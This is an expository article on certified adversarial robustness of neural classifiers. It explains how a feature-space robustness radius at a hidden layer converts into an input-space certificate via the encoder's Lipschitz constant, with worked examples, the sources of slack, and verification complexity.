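# Perturbing hidden-layer features: what robustness there implies for robustness to input changes

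## Background: adversarial examples, hidden features and certified radii

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list and passes it to the next layer. An image classifier, for instance, takes a list of pixel values and computes a score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly. A network is robust at an input if every sufficiently small change leaves the answer the same. Most research on robustness concerns changes to the input, but one can also study changes to the lists passed between layers and ask what robustness to those changes implies about robustness to input changes.

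### Encoder and head

A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output, and the list of numbers it produces for one input is a feature vector (also called a hidden state or latent representation). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write a network of $K$ layers as $\phi_K(\phi_{K-1}(\dots\phi_1(x)))$. Applying only the first $k$ layers, with $k < K$, gives the feature vector at layer $k$.

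Any hidden layer can be used to divide a network into two parts. The encoder h maps the input x to that layer's feature vector h(x), and the head g maps the feature vector to the network's output g(h(x)). This division changes no weights, and a network can be divided in as many ways as it has hidden layers. Dividing it at an early layer gives a short encoder and a head that performs nearly all the computation, while dividing it just before the last layer leaves a head that is usually a single linear map.

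### Norms and balls

The size of a change is usually measured with a norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the p-norm of a list z as $\left(\sum_i |z_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. The two cases that matter here are the L2 norm (p = 2), which is ordinary straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm (the limit as p goes to infinity), which is the largest absolute entry in the list. The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all points whose distance from x, in the chosen norm, is at most ε.

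Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so radii are often written as fractions of 255. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate the L2 norm by noting that a change of length 1.0 is enough to move one pixel from 0 to 255 or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 instead lets every pixel move by up to 8 levels at once.

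Radii in different norms can't be compared directly. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. A change of 8/255 to every number, the most that an L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows, has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An L2 radius of 36/255, which is common in the literature, allows changes of at most about a twelfth that length, even though 36/255 is more than four times 8/255.

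### The standard definition of an adversarial example

Let f be a classifier and x an input with correct label y, where f(x) = y. The perturbed input x + δ is an adversarial example if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y. Jung and Szyller (2026) use essentially this definition in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, and it is still the usual one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that are indistinguishable to the human eye, only one of which the network labels correctly. The bound ε is a proxy for this visual similarity. Other definitions measure closeness elsewhere, for example between feature vectors.

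Two groups independently arrived at the idea of adversarial examples around 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), working in computer security, described their attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the online copy of a 2013 conference paper). They used gradient descent to alter malicious PDF files so that a detector would accept them as legitimate, keeping each altered sample within a maximum distance of the original. They attacked neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues worked on image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They constructed one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

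### Worst-case perturbations and random noise

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging vector within the size limit, and finding it requires knowledge of the network. Random noise is drawn from a fixed distribution, usually Gaussian, that does not depend on the network.

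Crafted perturbations can cause far more errors than random noise of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on half of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 2% of the test images. Crafted perturbations with an average size of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square, on a 0-to-1 scale) raised the error to 100%, while Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.06 raised it to 2.2%. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

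A linear score shows why a worst-case perturbation does more damage than a random one of the same length. Suppose the score is w·x, so that a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. Among perturbations of L2 length r, the most damaging one is parallel to w and changes the score by r‖w‖. A random perturbation of the same length is spread over all d dimensions of the input space and typically changes the score by only about r‖w‖/√d. For MNIST, d is 784 and √d is 28, so random noise has to be roughly 28 times longer to change the score as much. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that their mostly linear behaviour is the primary cause of adversarial examples.

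This makes phrases like "robust to bounded noise" easy to misread, because people use them for both random and worst-case perturbations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls ε a "noise level" in a purely worst-case definition, while Cohen and colleagues use "noise" for Gaussian samples. The MNIST network above is robust to noise of size 0.06 in the random sense but not at all in the worst-case sense. The same ambiguity arises for perturbations of a feature vector, where it is easier to miss because nobody can look at a feature vector and judge whether the change is small.

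### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can test every point in a ball, so researchers usually test robustness by attacking the network. A typical attack starts at x, takes a step that increases the network's error, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. If the attack finds a wrong answer, this proves that the network is not robust at x. If it finds none, we know only that this specific attack failed, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

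*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. The defence adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several hidden layers. Against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. But the randomness and the combining rule left the attack without useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues replaced the combining rule with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. This, along with a longer search, lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning of the attack lowered it to about 11%.

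Attacks can also underestimate robustness. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, so its attack results were wrong too.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a computed proof that a classifier's answer stays constant within some radius of an input x. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) distinguish the robust radius from the certified radius. The robust radius is the distance from x to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, or zero if the classifier is already wrong at x. The certified radius is the radius a method can prove, which is a lower bound on the robust radius.

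The gap between the two exists because the exact computation is hard. For networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), deciding whether a damaging perturbation exists is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. Practical methods are therefore mostly conservative. They either prove that no damaging perturbation exists or give no result, and they sometimes give no result even when none exists. A small certified radius alone therefore does not show whether the network is fragile or the proof is loose.

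Some certificates are deterministic, and others hold with a stated probability. The main probabilistic example is randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Although the method uses random noise, its guarantee covers worst-case perturbations.

A certificate is also much easier to refute than an attack result. A reported robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures, whereas Jung and Szyller observe that a single counterexample within the certified radius refutes a certificate. This does happen, usually through the software, which uses floating-point arithmetic even though the theorem behind the certificate is about real numbers. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58,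 although adversarial examples existed well inside that radius.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as r grows. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks whose outputs for two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs themselves, reports some of the strongest recent L2 results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares methods for the L-infinity norm. The table also includes ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

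| Data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | *LipNeXt* |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | *LipNeXt* |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | *LipNeXt* |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | *LipNeXt* |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
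| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |

Even on small images, classifiers with certified robustness at the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255 are still much less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary classifiers.

Certified accuracy depends on the radius, and which of two methods is ahead can change from one radius to another, so many papers summarize it with the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with every misclassified input counted as zero. Zhai and colleagues point out that this equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, their method has the higher average (0.556 against 0.538), but the rival has the higher certified accuracy at radius 0.75 (47% against 43%).

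A worse problem than lost detail is that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input can reach an arbitrarily large average if one draws enough noisy samples, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. On a dataset with two equally common classes, they compare this constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 samples its average is lower, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it is higher again. Sun and colleagues want the field to stop using the metric for randomized smoothing, and their argument is persuasive. When a paper reports only this average, the underlying certified accuracies are worth checking.

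A certificate establishes only that a model's answer is stable. The constant classifier is perfectly stable because its answer never changes, but it is wrong on half the data. If a model is confidently wrong at x, its certificate guarantees only that it keeps giving the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Certified accuracy adds a separate check for correctness by comparing the answer at x with a human label.

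### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two of its inputs. For an encoder h, it is the smallest number L such that

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If L is 3, an input change of length 0.1 moves the feature vector by at most 0.3. In practice, we usually know only an upper bound on L. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist.

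The feature shift is the distance that the feature vector moves. It has no fixed meaning on its own, because features have no natural unit. If we multiplied every feature by ten and had the head first divide by ten, the network would compute the same function of its input, but the head would tolerate feature shifts ten times as large. So a claim that a head withstands feature shifts of a certain size needs a companion claim about the encoder. At any chosen layer, we need to know how far an input change of size ε can move the feature vector, and how far the feature vector can move before the head's answer changes. If the first distance is smaller than the second, no input change of size ε can alter the answer.

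## How a guarantee on features becomes a guarantee on inputs

Suppose we have proved that the head gives the same answer for every feature vector within a distance R_F (the feature-space radius) of the encoder's output h(x). If we can also bound how far h(x) moves when the input x changes, we can convert R_F into a radius around x.

### The theorem and its proof

Assume that the head's answer is the same at h(x) and at every feature vector z with ‖z − h(x)‖ < R_F, and that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Then the network's answer is the same at x and at every input x′ with

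$$\|x' - x\| < \frac{R_F}{L}.$$

The proof takes one line. For any such x′,

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| < L \cdot \frac{R_F}{L} = R_F,$$

so h(x′) lies inside the ball where the head's answer does not change. If R_F is 1.2 and L is 3, no input change shorter than 0.4 can alter the answer.

The proof doesn't depend on what kinds of layers the two parts contain or how R_F was obtained. The two distances can also use different norms. For example, we could measure input changes in L-infinity and feature changes in L2, as long as L is a bound for that pair of norms.

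R_F must be a worst-case radius because the feature shift caused by a crafted input is not random. Robustness to random feature noise is useful here only after a method like randomized smoothing converts it into a worst-case guarantee. The theorem then applies to the head that takes the majority vote. If the bound on the encoder is deterministic, the input guarantee holds with the same probability as the feature guarantee.

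L must be the Lipschitz constant of the encoder. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) uses the theorem to certify a network that adds noise at a hidden layer. Its Theorem 1 is false as worded because it defines L as the Lipschitz constant of the classifier f_c, which is the head. The proof is correct and uses the constant of the encoder f_e. For example, if the encoder multiplies its input by 100, the head has Lipschitz constant 1, and R_F = 1, then dividing R_F by the head's constant gives an input-space radius of 1. But an input change of 0.01 already moves the feature vector to the edge of the ball.

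L also has to be a proven upper bound. The radius is inversely proportional to L, so underestimating L makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to compute the norm of a weight matrix, can cause this error because it approaches the true value from below. The same concern applies to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's feature vectors, derive a feature-space radius from the fit, and convert it into an input-space radius using the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. But they estimate that constant with CLEVER, which extrapolates from gradients at sampled points and doesn't guarantee a bound. They report a certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, against 60.2% for the best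 competing method they compared. Without a proven bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the 78.2% is an estimate of robustness, not a certified accuracy in the usual sense.

### The local form

A global L must be at least as large as the encoder's steepest slope, even if that slope occurs far from x. Consider an encoder that takes a single number and has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 10 everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 10. If x = 0 and R_F = 0.5, the theorem gives an input-space radius of 0.05, although the input has to move by 0.5 to move the feature by 0.5.

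We can avoid this loss by looking only at inputs near x. Let s(r) be the largest feature shift that any input change of size up to r can cause:

$$s(r) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|.$$

Whenever s(r) < R_F, the network's answer is constant within r of x. So the best input-space radius we can get out of R_F is the largest r for which every perturbation up to r keeps the feature shift below R_F:

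$$R = \sup\,\{\, r : s(r) < R_F \,\}.$$

Since s(r) is at most Lr, this radius is never smaller than R_F/L. In the example above it is 0.5.

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) states the problem in this form. A company runs an encoder as a cloud service, and customers train their own heads on the feature vectors it returns. Customers cannot inspect the encoder, so they certify the head alone, by any available method, and send the image and R_F to the service, which returns an input-space radius. Computing s(r) exactly would require a worst-case search through a neural network, so the service computes an upper bound on s(r) and uses binary search to find the largest r at which the bound stays below R_F. This sometimes rejects an r that is safe, so the resulting radius is valid but only a lower bound on R.

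A local Lipschitz constant also works, provided it holds over the whole ball we want to certify. If the encoder stretches distances from x by at most L_r for all input changes up to size r, the certified radius is the smaller of r and R_F/L_r. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, study a linear head on a nonlinear encoder. A ReLU unit whose input is far below zero at x outputs zero there and at every nearby input. We can therefore delete it from the weight matrices when we bound the encoder near x, which leaves matrices with smaller norms. In a network they trained on MNIST, at most half of the units in each layer were active on any test image. In typical settings their local bound was two to three times tighter than the global one.

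For some networks, only the local form is possible. Brau and colleagues explain that attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, have no finite Lipschitz constant. But the feature shift is still finite over a bounded ball of inputs, so s(r) exists and one can try to bound it.

The theorem treats the encoder and the head separately, so a bound on one encoder can be reused with many heads. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves two similar theorems, which bound the robustness of a linear predictor on a new task by the robustness of the representation it uses.

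### The exact radius of a linear head

For most heads, R_F is itself hard to compute and we have to settle for a lower bound. A linear head, which is usually what remains if we cut just before the last layer, is an exception. It gives each class j the score w_j·z + b_j. Let y be the winning class at h(x), and let m_j be the gap between its score and the score of class j. If the feature vector moves by η, the gap becomes

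$$m_j + (w_y - w_j)\cdot\eta \;\ge\; m_j - \|w_y - w_j\|\,\|\eta\|,$$

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: the inner product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. Class j therefore cannot catch up with y while ‖η‖ is less than m_j/‖w_y − w_j‖. At exactly that length it can, because η = −m_j(w_y − w_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖² makes the two scores equal. The feature-space radius is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes:

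$$R_F = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{m_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|}.$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula for linear classifiers, along with versions for other norms. If we measure feature changes in L-infinity, for example, the divisor is the sum of the absolute entries of w_y − w_j. The paper uses the formula to build an attack that repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and steps to the approximation's boundary.

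The exact distance to the boundary of a nonlinear head is intractable, so *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) approximates it at hidden layers in the same way. The approximation can exceed the true distance, so it cannot serve as R_F in the theorem. If we know a Lipschitz constant L_g for the head's scores, we can instead use the smallest score gap divided by √2·L_g. This is the standard certificate for Lipschitz networks, applied to the head alone.

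### A worked case

Let the input be two numbers and the encoder be a single ReLU layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 1).$$

The feature vector is h(x) = (3, 2). Let the head be linear with three classes, no biases, and weights w₁ = (4, 1), w₂ = (4, 0) and w₃ = (0, 4). The scores are 14, 12 and 8, so the network outputs class 1.

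| Rival class | Score gap | ‖w₁ − w_j‖ | Distance to boundary in feature space | Distance to boundary in input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.18 |

R_F is 1.2. Class 3 determines this value, even though class 2 is much closer in score, because a shift in the features changes the gap to class 3 up to five times as fast. The shortest damaging feature change is (−0.96, 0.72), which gives classes 1 and 3 the same score, 10.88.

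A's largest singular value, (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618, is the most it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU never increases distances. So L = 2.618 and the certified input-space radius is 1.2/2.618 ≈ 0.458.

This network is small enough that we can also compute the true radius. Both ReLU units stay active for all input changes shorter than about 1.34, so the network is linear within that distance. We can therefore apply the linear formula directly to the input, with Aᵀ(w₁ − w_j) in place of w₁ − w_j. For class 3 this vector is (5, 1), with length √26, and the distance is 6/√26 ≈ 1.18. The certificate is correct, but the true radius is about 2.6 times as large as the certified one.

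The local form wouldn't help, because this encoder stretches some changes by 2.618 right at x. The loss has another cause.

### Slack from direction

L depends on the direction that the encoder stretches most, and R_F depends on the direction in which the head is most fragile. The theorem has to hold even if these directions coincide. In the worked case, the most stretched direction in feature space is (0.85, 0.53), which is about 69 degrees from the line between h(x) and the nearest boundary.

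For a linear encoder with matrix W and a two-class linear head with weights u, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives the exact L2 radius, m/‖Wᵀu‖, where m is the score's distance from zero. The theorem gives m/(‖W‖‖u‖), which is smaller unless u points in the direction that Wᵀ stretches most.

The gap between the certificate and the true input robustness can be arbitrarily large. Suppose x is the origin and the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, so h = diag(10, 0.1) and L = 10. If the head changes its answer at z₁ = 1, then R_F is 1 and the certificate is 0.1. The certificate is exact here, because an input change of 0.1 along the first coordinate reaches the boundary. If the boundary is at z₂ = 1 instead, R_F, L and the certificate stay the same, but the input has to move by 10 along the second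 coordinate to change the answer, so the certificate is too small by a factor of 100. The local form also gives 0.1 in both cases, because s(r) measures only the length of the feature shift.

Real networks contain even more extreme differences between directions. If a linear layer takes in n numbers and outputs m, with m smaller than n, there are at least n − m dimensions of input changes that don't affect its output, whatever their size. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) computed such changes for CIFAR-10 images. At 32 times the base size, they altered the network's outputs by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Gaussian noise of the same size altered the outputs by 5.0, and adversarial perturbations altered them by 6.2 even at the base size. A single radius cannot capture these differences, because it depends only on the worst direction.

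Zeng and colleagues consider uneven stretching one of the main obstacles to using the theorem, because dividing by the largest stretch may leave a radius too small to compete with other methods. They therefore build the encoder from orthogonal layers, which stretch every direction equally.

We can sometimes tighten the certificate without changing what the network computes. In the example, multiply z₁ by 0.1 and z₂ by 10, and have the head undo this first. The encoder is now the identity, with L = 1, and the boundary moves from z₂ = 1 to z₂ = 10. The certificate rises from 0.1 to 10, which is the true radius. If the boundary is instead at z₁ = 1, the same rescaling moves it to z₁ = 0.1, and the certificate remains exact. The certificate therefore depends on how we scale each feature as well as on the network's function. This rescaling is equivalent to checking the head on an ellipse around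 the original feature vector instead of a ball.

### Feature vectors that no input produces

The ball of radius R_F may also contain feature vectors that the encoder cannot produce. Let the input be a single number, let h(x) = (x, 0), and let the head change its prediction at z₂ = 0.01. The feature-space radius is 0.01 and L is 1, so the certificate is 0.01. But the second feature is always zero, so no input crosses the boundary and the true input-space radius is infinite.

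The reachable set, meaning the feature vectors that inputs within a given ball can produce, is a line segment here, and the head is fragile only off that line. Inputs also reach only a small part of the feature space in any network whose hidden layer is wider than its input. Zeng and colleagues split a CIFAR-10 network at a layer with 32,768 features, by their count, while an image has only 3,072 numbers. The feature vectors of all possible images therefore form a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions, and most directions around h(x) lead off it. The outputs of a ReLU layer are also never negative, so if any entry of h(x) is zero, every ball around h(x) contains vectors with negative entries that no input can produce.

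Chen and colleagues note that, for a linear layer, a change to the features Ax corresponds to some input change only if it lies in the column space of A, the set of all vectors of the form Aδ. A method that checked the head only on feature vectors that input changes can produce would have no slack, but it would amount to certifying the whole network directly.

Like most practical certificates, the theorem is therefore sound but incomplete, since the radius it gives is correct but may be far smaller than the true one. Robustness to input changes also does not imply robustness to feature changes. The network with h(x) = (x, 0) withstands input changes of every size, but we can make R_F as small as we like by moving the boundary from 0.01 towards zero. So someone who finds a tiny feature perturbation that changes the head's prediction must still find an input that produces it to attack the network.

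The converse holds under the extra assumption that, for some positive number ℓ, every feature vector at a distance t from h(x) comes from some input within t/ℓ of x. In that case, if the network's answer is constant within r of x, the head's answer is constant within ℓr of h(x). An invertible linear encoder satisfies this assumption with ℓ equal to its smallest singular value, which is 0.1 for diag(10, 0.1). If an encoder preserves all distances and can produce every feature vector, ℓ and L are both 1 and the two radii are equal.

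Zeng and colleagues' encoder doesn't always preserve distances exactly, although they describe it that way. One of its components sorts small groups of numbers, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become the same list. This doesn't invalidate their certificates, because the theorem only requires that distances never grow.

### Rescaling the features

Features have no natural unit, so we can multiply them all by a number c > 0 and have the head first divide by c without changing what the network computes. The encoder's Lipschitz constant becomes cL and the feature-space radius becomes cR_F, so the certificate stays the same:

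$$\frac{cR_F}{cL} = \frac{R_F}{L}.$$

With c = 100, the worked case has a feature-space radius of 120 and a Lipschitz constant L of 261.8, and the certificate is still 0.458. A feature-space radius therefore doesn't determine robustness to input changes unless L is also known.

This can happen inside ordinary networks without any explicit step. ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for positive c, so a ReLU network can scale up the weights of one layer and scale down those of the next. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* notes that this changes the distances to the boundary at hidden layers but not the network's classifications. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) adds that rescaling can make a hidden-layer distance arbitrarily large, and that such distances are hard to compare between layers or models. Both papers discuss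 dividing each distance by a measure of how spread out the features are at that layer. This removes the dependence on c, which helps with comparisons, but it does not produce a certificate, because the spread of features across a dataset does not bound how far an input change can move them.

The same issue affects training. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines the margin at any hidden layer as the distance from the feature vector to the final decision boundary, and trains networks to have large margins at these layers. If training targets only this margin, a network can increase it by making its features larger, without increasing the margin at the input. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) similarly points out that increasing the gap between scores does not necessarily increase the distance to the boundary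 in input space, so the paper penalizes small input-space margins instead.

A large score gap does not by itself imply robustness to input changes. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a score gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but an input change of only about 0.07 reduces the gap to zero. If we treat the scores as the features, R_F is 10.2/√2, or about 7.2. The input change must move the scores at least that far, so the network stretches some distances by a factor of at least 100. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

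Zeng and colleagues take the rescaling argument too far. They write that any encoder with Lipschitz constant L splits into multiplication by L followed by an orthogonal network, and conclude that orthogonal encoders are representative of encoders in general. But dividing an encoder by L only makes its Lipschitz constant 1. The result need not be orthogonal, because scaling all the features equally leaves any uneven stretching in place. For example, dividing diag(10, 0.1) by 10 gives diag(1, 0.01), which still shrinks the second coordinate a hundredfold.

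### Where to cut the network

We can apply the theorem at any layer, and the certificate will usually differ between layers. If we split the network before the first layer, the encoder is the identity, L is 1, and R_F is already the input-space radius we want. The conversion adds no slack, but the head is the whole network, so we still have to solve the original problem.

If we cut after the last layer, the features are the scores and the head picks the largest. This is a linear head in which w_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so ‖w_y − w_j‖ is √2. The certificate is the smallest score gap divided by √2·L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This is the L2 certificate that Brau and colleagues present for Lipschitz networks. R_F is trivial to compute here, so the only difficulty is bounding L.

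For the layers in between, suppose we know the exact feature-space radius R_k at each layer k, and we bound the encoder by multiplying the Lipschitz constants ℓ₁, …, ℓ_k of its layers. The certificate can then never improve as the cut moves deeper. To see why, treat layer k + 1 as a small encoder of its own, which takes the features at layer k as its input. The theorem gives R_k ≥ R_{k+1}/ℓ_{k+1}, and dividing both sides by ℓ₁⋯ℓ_k gives

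$$\frac{R_k}{\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k} \;\ge\; \frac{R_{k+1}}{\ell_1 \cdots \ell_{k+1}}.$$

The product allows for the worst case, in which the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most.

Cutting the network at a deeper layer can give a larger certificate if we use the encoder's exact Lipschitz constant instead of the product of the layers' constants. Suppose the first layer is diag(10, 0.1), the second is diag(0.1, 10), and the head changes its answer when the second coordinate reaches 10. After one layer, the boundary is at z₂ = 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, so the certificate is 0.1. The two layers together are the identity, so cutting after the second gives a certificate of 10, which is the true radius. With the product bound, L ≤ 10 × 10 = 100, and the certificate after two layers is still 0.1.

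In practice we rarely know R_k exactly. An early cut leaves a long nonlinear head, for which most methods can prove only a fraction of the true radius. A late cut leaves a head with a simple formula but a long encoder, whose bound may be very loose. The best place to cut depends on which half we can bound more tightly. Zeng and colleagues tried several cuts on CIFAR-10 and found that the average certified radius was smallest at the deepest one. But their deeper cuts also required more orthogonal layers and lowered accuracy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of loose bounds.

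Width matters as well as depth. At a layer wider than the input, no input can produce most feature perturbations, so the head may have to withstand many changes that never occur. At a narrower layer, nearby inputs can sometimes produce every feature vector close to h(x), in which case a small enough ball around h(x) contains no unreachable features.

The distance between feature vectors also limits R_F. If two inputs get different answers and their feature vectors are a distance D apart, their feature-space radii cannot add up to more than D, because the balls would then overlap and the head would have to give both answers at the points they share. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of pretrained encoders for medical images, similarly proves that a head with Lipschitz constant L_g can separate two feature vectors by a margin m on each side of its threshold only if they are at least 2m/L_g apart. A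 deeper layer can therefore offer a better certificate only if it moves differently labelled inputs apart without stretching small input changes by as much.

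## Why checking a ball of features can be easier than checking a ball of inputs

Cutting a network in two helps only if the head is easier to check on a ball of feature vectors than the whole network is on a ball of inputs. There are four reasons to expect this: the head has fewer layers, a gradient search runs through less of the network, hidden states are continuous even when the input is text, and the feature vector may be shorter than the input. Each reason holds only under certain conditions.

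### Exact verification

Exact verification determines whether any input in a given region leads to a given kind of output, such as a wrong class. A ReLU unit is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. If we fix the state of every unit, the network becomes linear, and for an L-infinity ball the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of combinations of states, since splitting on every unit can turn a network with n ReLU units into 2ⁿ separate problems, as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains.

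This is also why the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A list of unit states is short, and we can check with one linear program whether some input in the region produces those states and the forbidden output.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that the problem is also as hard as any in NP by building logical formulas out of ReLU units. They start from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a and "a or b or c" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), then adds up the clauses' values. The sum equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

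Inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs a way to rule these out. For each input it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had used a different formula in the original proof, and Sälzer and Lange found that it let through every value between 0 and 1.

In practice, verifiers rarely have to try every combination of active and inactive ReLU units. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ (2³⁰⁰) combinations, but the solver could ignore many of the units. Networks in the current verification competition are much larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark for VGG-16,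 an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with perturbations to anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. The designers of the competition's two vision transformers shrank them to two and three layers to make verification feasible, and the perturbations have an L-infinity radius of only 1/255.

### What we save by verifying only the head

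A verifier only has to split uncertain units, which are those whose state can change somewhere in the ball. Suppose a network has 40 uncertain units for some input ball, 25 in the encoder and 15 in the head. Verifying the whole network may take 2⁴⁰ linear programs, about a trillion, while verifying the head alone may take 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

However, the head can have more uncertain units on a ball of features than on the feature vectors that real inputs produce. Suppose the encoder always outputs two equal numbers, z₁ = z₂, and a unit in the head computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂ + 0.5). This unit is active for every input. But a feature ball of radius 1 includes vectors with z₁ − z₂ = −1.41, so the unit becomes uncertain. If ten more units in the example above become uncertain this way, the count rises from 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵, about 34 million. That is still far below a trillion, but the size of the reduction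 depends on how many extra units the ball makes uncertain.

A head can be hard to check even if it is short or narrow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network ever outputs a positive number is NP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 and have at most four units per layer. Verification is easier when nonlinear units are absent or few. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* notes that a network without them needs only a linear program, and for a linear head we already have an exact formula. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

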